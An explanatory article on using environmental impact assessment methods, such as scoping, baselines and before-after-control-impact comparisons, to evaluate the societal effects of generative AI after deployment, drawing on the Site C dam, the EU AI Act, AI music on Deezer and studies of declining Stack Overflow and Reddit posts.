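# Environmental Impact Assessment as a Model for Evaluating Generative AI After Deployment

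## How environmental impact assessment works and why it was proposed for AI

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure, usually required by law, for studying a project's likely environmental and often social effects before an authority decides whether to approve it. Such projects include mines, motorways, dams and waste incinerators. In many countries, the company or public body that wants to build the project carries out the study; in the United States, the responsible federal agency does. Other officials and the public comment before the authority decides, and approval often comes with conditions. The United States was the first country to require EIA in national law, in 1969, and most of the world has followed. Since about 2018, scholars and campaigners have proposed the procedure, or parts of it, as a model for judging how artificial intelligence affects society.

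### One dam, from proposal to follow-up

Site C is a hydroelectric dam on the Peace River in northern British Columbia, Canada. Its sponsor is BC Hydro, the province's publicly owned electricity company. The dam is 60 metres high, and its reservoir is 83 kilometres long.

Screening, the first step, determines whether a project needs an assessment. There was little doubt that a dam this size would need one. BC Hydro submitted a project description in May 2011, and that August the provincial assessment office issued an order bringing the dam into the process. Smaller proposals often go no further than screening. In the United States, an agency that is unsure whether a project's effects will be significant writes a short preliminary assessment. Behimer and Courchesne explain in *NEPA Without CEQ* that this document commonly ends in a finding of no significant impact, and that most federal projects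 never get the full study.

Scoping determines which effects, places and periods an assessment covers. The Site C Joint Review Panel's *Report of the Joint Review Panel* (2014) describes how BC Hydro did this for a dam. After consulting governments, Indigenous groups and the public, BC Hydro listed "valued components", the things worth protecting, such as fish. For each one, it defined a local area, where the dam itself might do harm, and a regional area, where other activities might add to that harm. These boundaries matter because the assessment may not cover an effect that falls outside them.

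Assessors next establish the baseline, the condition of a valued component against which they measure change. Mercury in fish is one example. When a reservoir floods soil, the rotting plant matter helps bacteria turn mercury already in the ground into methylmercury. This builds up along the food chain, and too much of it can damage the brain and nerves of people who eat the fish. Mercury levels in samples from 2010 and 2011 were among the lowest in Canada. In samples from 2017 to 2020, they were about twice as high, although the reservoir did not yet exist. BC Hydro's *Methylmercury Monitoring Plan* (2024) lists a warmer and wetter climate, forest fires and logging as possible reasons, but says the cause is unknown.

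The project's sponsor predicts what will happen with the project and without it, then compares the two. The prediction without the dam includes other projects that are likely to go ahead, so that the comparison does not attribute their effects to the dam. BC Hydro expects mercury in the reservoir's fish to reach three to four times the 2017–2020 level, on average, within five to eight years of flooding, and then to fall back over two or three decades. A threefold rise from this baseline means about twice as much mercury as the same rise from the level in older samples. The sponsor then looks for ways to avoid, minimise, repair or compensate for each harm, in that order of preference. It judges whether the remaining harm is significant based on how large it is, how far it reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

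Consultation lasted 26 months while BC Hydro wrote its impact statement, which ran to more than 18,000 pages. The federal and provincial governments jointly appointed a three-person panel, which questioned the company and then held 26 days of public hearings in nearby communities, according to the Site C Joint Review Panel's *Joint Review Panel for Site C Project Issues Report* (2014). The panel concluded that the dam would significantly harm fish, some birds, bats and rare plants, and Indigenous peoples' traditional use of the land. It also found that some cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of past, present and foreseeable activities, were already significant without the dam.

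The panel could only advise. In November 2014 the federal environment minister agreed that significant harm was likely, and the cabinet decided that the harm was "justified in the circumstances". The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Decision Statement* attaches binding conditions to that approval. BC Hydro must release at least 390 cubic metres of water a second and set water-quality thresholds above which it has to act. For the first 20 years of operation, it must also compare the assessment's forecasts of water flow, water level and ice with instrument measurements. According to BC Hydro's *Environmental Programs*, the federal and provincial approvals together carry more than 1,000 conditions.

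The last stage, follow-up, involves monitoring the project after approval, comparing the results with the predictions and conditions, and acting on any differences. According to BC Hydro's *Acid Rock Drainage Metal Leachate Management Plan Water Quality 2025 Annual Report*, the reservoir began to fill in August 2024 and the sixth and final generating unit started a year later. The company must test fish for mercury every year for ten years, then every five years until levels settle, so it will take years to learn whether the forecast was accurate. In its *Indigenous Community Sampling Program Annual Report 2024* (2025), BC Hydro explains that its sampling is now moving from recording the baseline to tracking change, and that the results will shape its advice on how many servings of each fish people can safely eat.

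The UN Environment Programme's review of national laws, *Assessing Environmental Impacts*, shows that most follow roughly this order. The *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart* from IAIA, the field's professional association, also includes two feedback steps. A sponsor whose project is not approved can redesign and resubmit it, and lessons from follow-up inform later assessments.

### Where the procedure came from and what it can require

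The US National Environmental Policy Act followed a decade of growing environmental concern and a series of disasters, including a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Ohio. Congress passed it with large majorities in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement must cover the project's expected effects, any unavoidable harm, and the alternatives. The European Community adopted a directive on project assessment in 1985, and many countries now also assess public plans and programmes, a practice called strategic environmental assessment. National rules still vary widely. IISD (2018), summarising the UN review, reported that some countries had strengthened theirs while others were weakening them.

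Environmental impact assessment expanded early to include social effects. The American act referred to the *human* environment, and social impact assessment developed there alongside environmental assessment during the 1970s. In 1974 the Canadian government asked the judge Thomas Berger to investigate the social, economic and environmental effects of a gas pipeline through the Yukon and the Mackenzie Valley. Berger heard extensively from the Indigenous people who lived there, and recommended a ten-year delay in the valley and no pipeline at all across the northern Yukon. By the time of Site C, social, economic, health and heritage effects were formally assessed alongside environmental ones. This precedent is essential for applying the procedure to AI, since most of the effects in question are social.

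Many of these laws require a procedure but not a particular outcome. The Site C assessment found significant harm, and the government approved the dam anyway. American courts also interpret the National Environmental Policy Act as requiring only a procedure. Behimer and Courchesne note that nobody has ever used it to overturn the substance of an agency's decision. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the act "purely procedural" in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying oil out of the Uinta Basin. The court held that the agency did not have to study the extra drilling the line might encourage or the refining at the other end. Also in 2025, the White House's environmental council withdrew the government-wide rules for applying the act, though the act remains in force.

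The case for a purely procedural duty is that officials who must study harm in public will find it harder to ignore. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, accepts that public debate is a central purpose of the American statement, but also reports the standard complaints that it requires disclosure without substance, happens only once, before the project starts, and brings no continuing duty to monitor. The Canadian conditions for Site C did include such a duty, adding decades of monitoring to the forecast and debate that the American statute provides. This difference matters when choosing which law to copy for AI, because monitoring is more valuable than the forecast and debate for systems already in use.

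### Generative models and evaluation after release

A generative model is an AI system that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The company that trains the model is the developer. Deployment means putting the model to use, and the organisation that does so is the deployer. For example, a bank might build a model into its customer service, or a school might give one to its pupils. The developer is often a deployer too, because it runs its own chatbot.

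Before release, a developer can test how often a model answers a fixed set of questions wrongly, or whether it will help with a crime, and people try to predict effects on society from the results. Ex-post evaluation examines a system already in use to determine what has changed and how much of the change the system caused. BC Hydro's threefold-to-fourfold estimate was a prediction, while the mercury readings from the filled reservoir were ex-post evidence. Predicted and actual effects probably differ more for a generative model than for a dam. A developer can establish through testing that a model invents sources in a certain share of its answers, but not how many people will rely on those answers, whether they will check them, or how several rival models with the same fault will together affect public knowledge.

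### Harm to a person, a group and a society

An evaluator also has to know what kinds of harm to look for. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as the wrongful thwarting of an interest and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is thwarted. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Someone who suffers discrimination as a result suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the group whom the system treats this way. Societal harm thwarts the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everyone shares, including white people and people who are never scanned.

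Smuha would distinguish society's interest from that of a collective, even one that includes everybody, because wanting to live in a society free of discrimination is different from wanting not to suffer it oneself. A sceptic could dispute this philosophical distinction. The legal distinction is much firmer, because European law mostly relies on people who can show an injury of their own to bring a case, and the rest of society cannot show one.

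Smuha finds the same pattern in pollution. Damage often appears long after the act that caused it. One discharge into a river, like one use of an algorithm, may do little harm, but the harm adds up when many parties do the same, and none of them feels responsible for the total. Individual lawsuits are a weak remedy because people may not know they have been harmed, may have suffered too little harm to justify the cost of a case, or may have consented to the practice in exchange for a service they wanted. Environmental law responded by relying less on injured individuals to sue. It requires assessments in advance, funds public bodies to monitor the environment, and lets the public obtain information and challenge decisions without proving personal injury.

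Smuha's examples predate the widespread use of chatbots, but chatbots fit the pattern well enough. One false answer about a voting deadline hurts few people, while millions of false answers, given over years by several companies' models, could make public information less reliable for everybody, including people who never use a chatbot. Hardly anyone harmed in this way would have a claim worth taking to court.

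Smuha concedes that the parallel is weak in one respect, because harm to democracy or the rule of law is harder to see and measure than an oil spill. Measurement may be the bigger problem. A laboratory can measure methylmercury in a trout even though nobody can see it, but there is no agreed test for the health of public debate.

### How the idea reached AI

Proposals to adapt environmental impact assessment to AI began with government use. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed impact assessments for the algorithms that public agencies use. Specialists in environmental assessment soon called for broader assessments. In IISD's *Should We Have Impact Assessments for Disruptive Technologies?*, Jiří Dusík, Alan Bond and Barry Sadler pointed out that disruptive digital technologies, unlike incinerators, are not required to undergo an assessment. They called this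 a "pre-NEPA" phase, after the US National Environmental Policy Act. Smuha extended the argument to societal harm in 2021 and proposed, among other things, a public agency to monitor it. The legal scholar Athena Christofi later took up the assessment of cumulative effects.

Legislators have adopted only part of the environmental model for AI. According to Kaminski, a Washington State bill came closest to requiring an environmental impact statement, with public comment on draft assessments before approval. Most AI rules come from product safety law or from companies' internal risk management, and Kaminski expects that companies will never share much of the resulting work outside their walls.

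Three features of generative AI make the environmental model hard to apply. First, its harms are diffuse. The mercury at Site C follows a known path from flooded soil to bacteria to fish to the people who eat them, but a decline in trust or in students' writing has many possible causes, and many models, deployers and users may each contribute a little. Second, the models change quickly. BC Hydro chose its site in 1978 and will deliver its first long-run check of the ice forecasts in 2031 or 2032, according to its *Annual Update of the Implementation Schedule for Federal Decision Statement Conditions* (2023). Developers replace a generative model within months, so a careful study may describe one that hardly anybody still uses. Third, a generative model has no fixed site. People use the same model in classrooms, hospitals and newsrooms in dozens of countries at once, so assessors have no geographic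 boundary for a study area and no unaffected area to use as a comparison.

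## Deciding what to assess when there is no site and no permit

An assessment will omit any effect that nobody decides to study, however good the science. Officials can screen and scope a dam or a motorway fairly easily because they know where it will be, how big it is, who wants to build it and whose approval it needs. Most of those facts are missing for a generative model.

### How officials screen and scope a project

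Screening usually begins with a list of project types. The European Union's directive on project assessment has two such lists. Projects on the first always need an assessment, and many entries carry a minimum size, such as dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of water, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, and pig farms with more than 3,000 places for fattening pigs. The second list covers types of project that only sometimes do serious harm, such as wind farms and holiday villages. For these, each member state sets its own thresholds, has officials examine each proposal, or does both. The officials look at the project itself, the sensitivity of its surroundings and its likely effects. British Columbia also uses a list with thresholds. It reviews new power stations of 50 megawatts or more, and Site C, at 1,100 megawatts, is well above that threshold.

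Size is a crude measure of harm. A farm with 3,001 pigs pollutes hardly more than one with 2,999. Lawmakers accept this because anyone can count pigs in advance, so the decision is quick and hard to dispute. But sponsors can stay just below the size threshold, and the harm from small projects that escape review can add up. Case-by-case review can catch a small project in a sensitive place, but it takes officials' time and gives sponsors more to argue about.

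Scoping then has to turn a general worry into something people can measure. In *Conceptualization*, a study of how laws define the things they protect from cumulative harm, Nelson (2025) points out that "clean water" could mean a river fit for swimming, a town supply that meets detailed drinking-water standards, or a lake clear enough to attract tourists. An assessor would need a different indicator for each: bacteria for the river, a list of chemicals for the town supply, and visibility for the lake. The assessor also has to set an area and a period, and ideally a threshold beyond which further change is unacceptable, so that people know when to step in. Small choices of wording also affect enforcement. If the rules for irrigation water cover pesticides but not nitrates, officials will look for farmers who overuse pesticides and ignore those who produce too much nitrate.

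Nelson wants the law to settle these matters before anyone proposes a project, or at least to provide a process for settling them. When officials decide what matters separately for each proposal, they tend to accept existing conditions as normal, and the standard drops a little each time.

### What a fixed site supplies

At Site C, assessors could settle many scoping questions from the project's location. They could draw the reservoir on a map, follow the river downstream, and see which communities to consult and where to sample fish. BC Hydro was clearly responsible for the project and for most of the information about it. It could not flood the valley until two governments approved, so it had a strong reason to produce a thorough study and accept conditions.

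Location alone can't identify everyone a generative model affects, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter's chatbot ranks last. Several companies may share responsibility for that ranking. In most places, no authority has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before release. Even where one does, an evaluation after release comes too late to inform that decision. Its findings can matter only if someone has other powers, such as ordering changes, imposing fines or taking the product off the market.

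Data centres are an exception. They occupy land, draw on a local grid and water supply, and usually need planning permission, so ordinary environmental assessment can cover them. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water their generative AI uses. Most published estimates concern the electricity needed to train a model. Nobody could say what share of data centres' electricity went to generative AI. An assessor could therefore know a data centre's exact total consumption and still be unable to tell how much of it was due to a particular model.

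### Four candidates for the "project"

Suppose many employers use a product built on a generative model to rank job applicants. An assessment could define the project as the base model, the model's current version, the ranking product, or the use of AI in recruitment as a whole.

The base model has an obvious owner, the developer, and there are plenty of test results for it. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) used workshops of specialists and a year of literature reviews to identify seven categories that evaluators can measure in a system with no particular application yet: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. A test of the base model could show that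 it scores the same CV lower under a different name, but not how many employers follow the ranking. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that tests without context give only narrow insights. The main advantage of studying the base model is that one fault in it can spread to every product built on it, and someone who studies the products one by one may never notice the common cause.

Treating a single version as the project is the most exact choice, since a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Responsibility is clear, and the developer has the data. But slow effects outlast any version. If recruiters gradually lose the habit of reading applications, they will have used many versions along the way, and assessing any one of them will not reveal the change. It makes more sense to record the version with every measurement than to build the assessment around it.

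The ranking product is the closest thing to a dam because it has a purpose, a company that sells it, and an identifiable group of people it affects. The best data would be the rankings, the eventual hires and the complaints, but the seller and the employers hold these and outsiders rarely see them. But if five sellers build on the same model and all five products reject the same applicant, each seller's assessment would find only one rejection, even though the applicant has lost access to much of the job market. An assessment of products would also miss the manager who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot.

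Only an assessment of recruitment as a whole would cover all of this. Researchers could gather the data from employment statistics, surveys and experiments with fictitious applications, without a developer's help. But recruitment has no sponsor, so a labour ministry would have to start the assessment and pay for it. The ministry might find that some group was getting fewer interviews and still be unable to tell which model was the cause, or whether AI was the cause at all. The assessment would also miss effects beyond recruitment, for example if schools began to teach pupils to write for machines.

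For societal harm, the sector is still the best place to start, because the interest at stake depends on the total effect, which is visible only at that level. The assessor can then treat models and products as stressors and ask what each contributes. In ordinary project assessment, the sponsor instead starts from a project and looks for what it might damage. Starting from the sector also requires a public body with the power to demand data. GAO had trouble making definitive statements about the harms of generative AI, partly because the technology kept changing and partly because private developers did not disclose key technical information.

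### What triggers scrutiny under the EU AI Act

Like environmental screening, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses lists, a size threshold and case-by-case decisions. These lead mostly to product-safety and risk-management duties, including some monitoring, rather than to a study of effects on society. The closest equivalent to an environmental statement is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out.

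An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The product route covers systems that are safety components of products, such as lifts or medical devices, that need an outside safety check. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, can conclude that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk. It must document that conclusion before release, and the authorities can ask to see it. The provider is then like a project sponsor doing its own case-by-case screening in environmental assessment.

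None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The rules for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components from 2 August 2028. The rules were postponed mainly because national arrangements and technical standards were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management.

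The Omnibus also affects systems already in use. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new dates falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment product released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Similarly, under environmental law, extending an existing runway can require its own assessment. Developers replace models so often that many older AI products may come under the rules fairly soon, if regulators treat a new model inside an otherwise unchanged product as a significant design change.

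Responsibility can also move when a company turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. The company becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. The original provider must still hand over technical documentation and describe known failures, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Under that exception, the new provider could have legal duties without all the information it needs to fulfil them.

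The Act's second main class is general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Omnibus did not change this threshold. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

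An AI developer can count training operations in advance, just as a pig farm's developer can count pigs. But a pig farm of a given size does about as much harm as it did ten years ago, whereas better training methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers pass the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

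Those criteria are more useful than the threshold for evaluation after release, because they include how many businesses and people use a model. Training computation is a reasonable trigger before release, when nobody knows how popular a model will be, but once the model is in use, its reach is a much better guide to the harm it could do to a society.

### Valued components for a society

Whatever starts an assessment, the assessor needs a list of things to protect. Researchers have produced several lists that the assessor could draw on. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the large-scale risks in them into 13 categories, from democracy and discrimination to warfare. They record what academics have written about and do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, so their list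 works better for checking for omissions than for setting priorities. Solaiman and colleagues list seven categories for the base system and five for society. The five for society are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

Unlike the lists, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), offers a way to find indicators. It divides evaluation into three layers and uses misinformation as an example. Capability tests can show how often a model produces false statements. Studies of human interaction can show whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and whether the product labels synthetic content. Evaluations of systemic impact look for damage to public knowledge or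 to trust in shared media, which depends in turn on things like fact-checking institutions. A bad result in one layer need not lead to a bad result in the next.

The table applies those layers to five valued components. The categories come from the three works, and the indicators are illustrations.

| Valued component | Category it draws on | Indicator in the model | Indicator among users | Indicator in society |
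|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable public information | Information (Uuk and colleagues); misinformation (Weidinger and colleagues) | Share of factual questions answered wrongly | Share of users who act on a wrong answer without checking | Share of people who hold false beliefs about, say, how to vote |
| Equal treatment | Discrimination (Uuk and colleagues); inequality (Solaiman and colleagues) | Score gap between identical CVs under different names | How often recruiters overrule a ranking | Gap in interview rates between groups |
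| A living from creative work | Labour and creativity (Solaiman and colleagues) | Share of outputs that people mistake for human work | How often buyers choose AI output over a commission | Income of working musicians or illustrators |
| Dispersed power | Power (Uuk and colleagues); concentration of authority (Solaiman and colleagues) | None obvious | Cost to a deployer of changing models | Share of all use that goes to the largest developers |
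| Energy and water supply | Environment (Uuk and colleagues); ecosystem and environment (Solaiman and colleagues) | Energy per answer | Answers per user per day | Electricity and water use due to AI |

Developers can fill in most of the model column by themselves. The society column is closest to what the public cares about, but it is also where other causes make AI's effects hardest to isolate. Musicians' incomes, for example, rose and fell for many reasons before AI could generate songs.

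Nelson's work suggests that thresholds will also be hard to set. Officials can set a limit for something narrow, such as the concentration of one pollutant. Broad concerns that involve people, such as environmental justice, are just as legitimate, but different officials will interpret them differently and struggle to agree on a threshold. Nearly everything in the table is a broad concern. Scientific evidence alone cannot determine what drop in interview rates, or in the reliability of information, is unacceptable, so a public body should set the thresholds openly. Otherwise each developer will choose its own, and Solaiman and colleagues note that developers and deployers often rely on evaluations built inside the same company.

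### Two indicators of AI music

The apparent scale of AI-generated music on Deezer, a French streaming service, depends on whether the indicator is uploads or streams. Deezer has run a tool for detecting such music since the start of 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the company's October announcement, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for 1–3% of streams.

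An assessor who chose uploads as the indicator would report that AI was taking over the supply of new music, while one who chose streams would report that hardly anyone listened to AI-generated music, and both reports would be accurate.

Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason that streams of AI music stay so low. The low figure therefore describes AI music under Deezer's restrictions and could be higher on a service that recommends such tracks freely, so it does not show that the restrictions are unnecessary.

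Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If that top rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up less than half of one per cent of all streams. The main harm would then be an attempt to take money from the royalty pool, and counts of uploads and streams don't measure that. Deezer excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments when it detects them. For musicians, the most informative figure would be their income, but the announcement gives only a forecast, from a study for an international body of authors' societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028.

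Deezer has an interest in these numbers because it sells its detection tool to other companies. The tool looks for fully AI-generated tracks, so the counts leave out songs made partly with AI. Still, it would be hard to get this information from listeners. In an Ipsos poll commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

The data came from a platform that distributes the output of many models, including Suno and Udio. Neither developer could have supplied the total, which is a practical reason to start with the sector. European law is unlikely to prompt such an assessment, because music generation is not among the high-risk uses and a model that only makes music is hardly general-purpose. The AI Act does require providers to mark synthetic audio as artificial, by 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August 2026. If they comply, other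 platforms will find it easier to count AI tracks.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

All of this depends on assessors knowing roughly what to look for, and Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that they do. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Sandvig said that algorithmic impact assessments draw on environmental ones and assume that some assessment is possible. Sandvig divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, and feared that the second group was quite large. Many scandals have involved results that nobody wanted. An assessment might have made some developers think harder, but other results would have been difficult to imagine.

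This is a serious problem for a single forecast made before release, but a smaller one for evaluating models in use, because the evaluator can revise the scope when monitoring finds something new. Nelson argues that laws should provide for this. For example, officials who had treated groundwater as separate from environmental justice may decide to include it when they learn that a poor community's wells are running dry because others pump too much. Similarly, reservoirs that Hydro-Québec flooded near James Bay around 1980 raised mercury in fish well beyond what planners had expected, and by the time of Site C, assessments routinely covered mercury.

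AI law has already had one such revision. The AI Act of 2024 did not ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. "Nudification" apps then spread widely, and the European Union added a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, which must include correcting misuse that people observe or report. Legislators took almost two years from the Act's entry into force to adopt the change. It is also weak evidence against Sandvig, because fake sexual images were a familiar problem long before 2024. The change shows that legislators can extend a list, but not that monitoring will discover problems nobody had thought of.

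Monitoring a fixed set of indicators will mostly find changes in those indicators, so finding other effects requires a different method. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish directed evaluation, which measures a risk chosen in advance, from exploratory evaluation, such as observing how people actually use a system. Exploratory evaluation can suggest new questions for directed tests. An assessment body would need to pay for both, and to set dates or events that require it to reconsider the scope, because a developer has little reason to ask for a wider one.

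Reopening the scope also has a drawback. If officials replace an indicator each time their concerns change, they lose the long record needed to detect a slow decline. Nelson therefore wants any revision to be open and to guard against a shifting baseline. For example, an assessor who adds royalty fraud to a study of AI music should keep counting uploads and streams the same way.

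## Measuring change against a baseline

An assessor who counts the same thing in the same way for years can see that it has changed, but not whether AI caused the change. Ecologists have the same problem when fish become scarcer downstream of a new factory, because the cause may be the factory's waste or a dry summer that affected every river in the region. They usually solve it by also monitoring a similar river nearby that has no new factory.

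### The before-after-control-impact design

In the before-after-control-impact design, or BACI, ecologists take measurements at a place that a project will affect and at a similar place that it will not, both before the project starts and afterwards. They then estimate its effect like this:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before)

The second bracket estimates what would have happened anyway. Schwarz (2025), in *Design and Analysis of BACI Studies*, calls the design very common in environmental impact assessment. Ecologists prefer it to a simple before-and-after comparison, in which any change with other causes would look like an effect of the project. Bailey, a professor at Ontario Tech University, traces the design to a 1979 handbook by Roger Green.

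Economists use the same calculation and call it difference-in-differences. If one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not, economists compare the changes in employment in the two states.

The estimate is right only if the two places would have changed by the same amount without the project, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't check this directly because the project went ahead, so they check whether the two places changed together in earlier years. The project must also not affect the control site, and it is hard to satisfy both conditions. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues (1986) advise choosing a control site far enough from a discharge to escape most of its influence, yet close enough to have the same weather. They consider the design unsuitable where local events give the two sites different long-term trends. This difficulty is common even in nature.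 In *Improving the ability of a BACI design to detect impacts*, a study of kelp forests, Rassweiler, Okamoto and colleagues (2021) warn that populations with a limited range and complicated natural fluctuations can violate the design's core assumptions.

According to *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs*, the design (BACI) works best when researchers know when and where the impact occurs and have enough data from before it. The time is fairly clear for chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first to attract a mass public, on 30 November 2022. But the impact has no single location, and people took up the technology gradually. Ecologists have a version of BACI for gradual effects, which Methods Blog (2017) describes for fish in a marine protected area. The analyst tests several shapes of change, such as a straight line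 or a curve that levels off, instead of assuming a sudden step.

### A worked example

Suppose that chatbots can answer most of the questions on one question-and-answer website but few of those on another. These figures for monthly posts are invented:

| | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed site | 100,000 | 60,000 | −40,000 |
| Comparison site | 50,000 | 45,000 | −5,000 |
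| Estimated effect | | | −35,000 |

A before-and-after comparison would blame chatbots for all 40,000 lost posts. The comparison site suggests that 5,000 of them would have disappeared anyway.

If chatbots also caused 4,000 of the comparison site's 5,000 losses, only 1,000 posts were lost for other reasons, and the true effect on the exposed site is −40,000 − (−1,000), or −39,000. The estimate is then too small because the comparison site was also exposed. Spillovers can also make the estimate too large. If chatbots had no effect on the comparison site's own users, but 2,000 posts moved there from the exposed site, the comparison site would have lost 7,000 without them, and the true effect would be −33,000.

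The subtraction also assumes that both sites would have lost the same *number* of posts. If they would instead have lost the same *percentage*, the exposed site would have fallen by 10% to 90,000, and the estimated effect would be −30,000. When sites differ a lot in size, researchers usually take logarithms of the counts to compare percentage changes.

Whichever version the assessor chooses, the result is a total, so nobody could say which 35,000 posts are missing or who would have benefited from reading them. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the same point about low-dose pollution, where researchers may find that exposure raises the risk of harm without being able to identify the individuals it harmed. A regulator can act on a total, but to divide responsibility among several developers, it would need further evidence about whose chatbots people used, and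 the effects of those chatbots may interact.

### Stack Overflow and the search for an unexposed website

Posts on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Within six months of the release, they had fallen to about 40,000 a week, a drop that would have taken more than two years at the earlier rate.

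*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to find out how much of its decline in posts was due to ChatGPT. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. Relative to these four sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and were down 25% by the end of that period.

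The researchers call 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through private networks that hide a user's location, and ChatGPT may have answered some mathematics questions too. This is the same error as the 4,000 posts in the invented example. But the figure is a lower bound only if nothing else damaged Stack Overflow in particular during those months. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the study's first version, allowed each site its own long-term trend and still found a fall of about 16%, which is some reassurance. The evidence was weaker for questions alone, where the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT took posts away from Stack Overflow, but weaker evidence of how many.

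Nobody could repeat the Stack Overflow comparison with the same controls today, because newer models are far better at mathematics and Chinese developers have released capable chatbots of their own. The more a website resembles Stack Overflow, the more likely it is that chatbots can replace it as well.

### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that when Stack Overflow is compared with other websites, the estimate includes the effects of anything that happened only to Stack Overflow. They instead compared communities within Reddit, counting monthly posts in 26 that give factual advice, on subjects such as tax and computer repair, and in 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot can't easily replace. The study compared December 2021 to May 2022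 with the same months a year later to keep seasonal swings from distorting the result.

Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. Taking statistical uncertainty into account, Ibrahim and Zaki rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. Gao and Hahn had earlier reported a fall of about 8.3% in Reddit advice communities, but they compared those communities only with themselves a year earlier.

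Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the correct answer was zero. For the advice communities, the average result was close to zero. Six "curiosity" communities, where people ask for simple explanations or for help identifying an odd object, lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT came out, a statistically significant loss. But they had also been losing about 18% a year on average at the earlier dates. Without those dates, an assessor could easily have reported a decline that began before ChatGPT as harm from AI.

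The same test also suggests that the 3.4% limit may be too precise. At individual dates when nothing had happened, the calculated change for advice communities ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. The comparison also covers only the first six months, when few people used chatbots. In 2024 and 2025, advice communities were 24% above the level predicted from hobby communities, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to place AI-written answers above its search results. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT.

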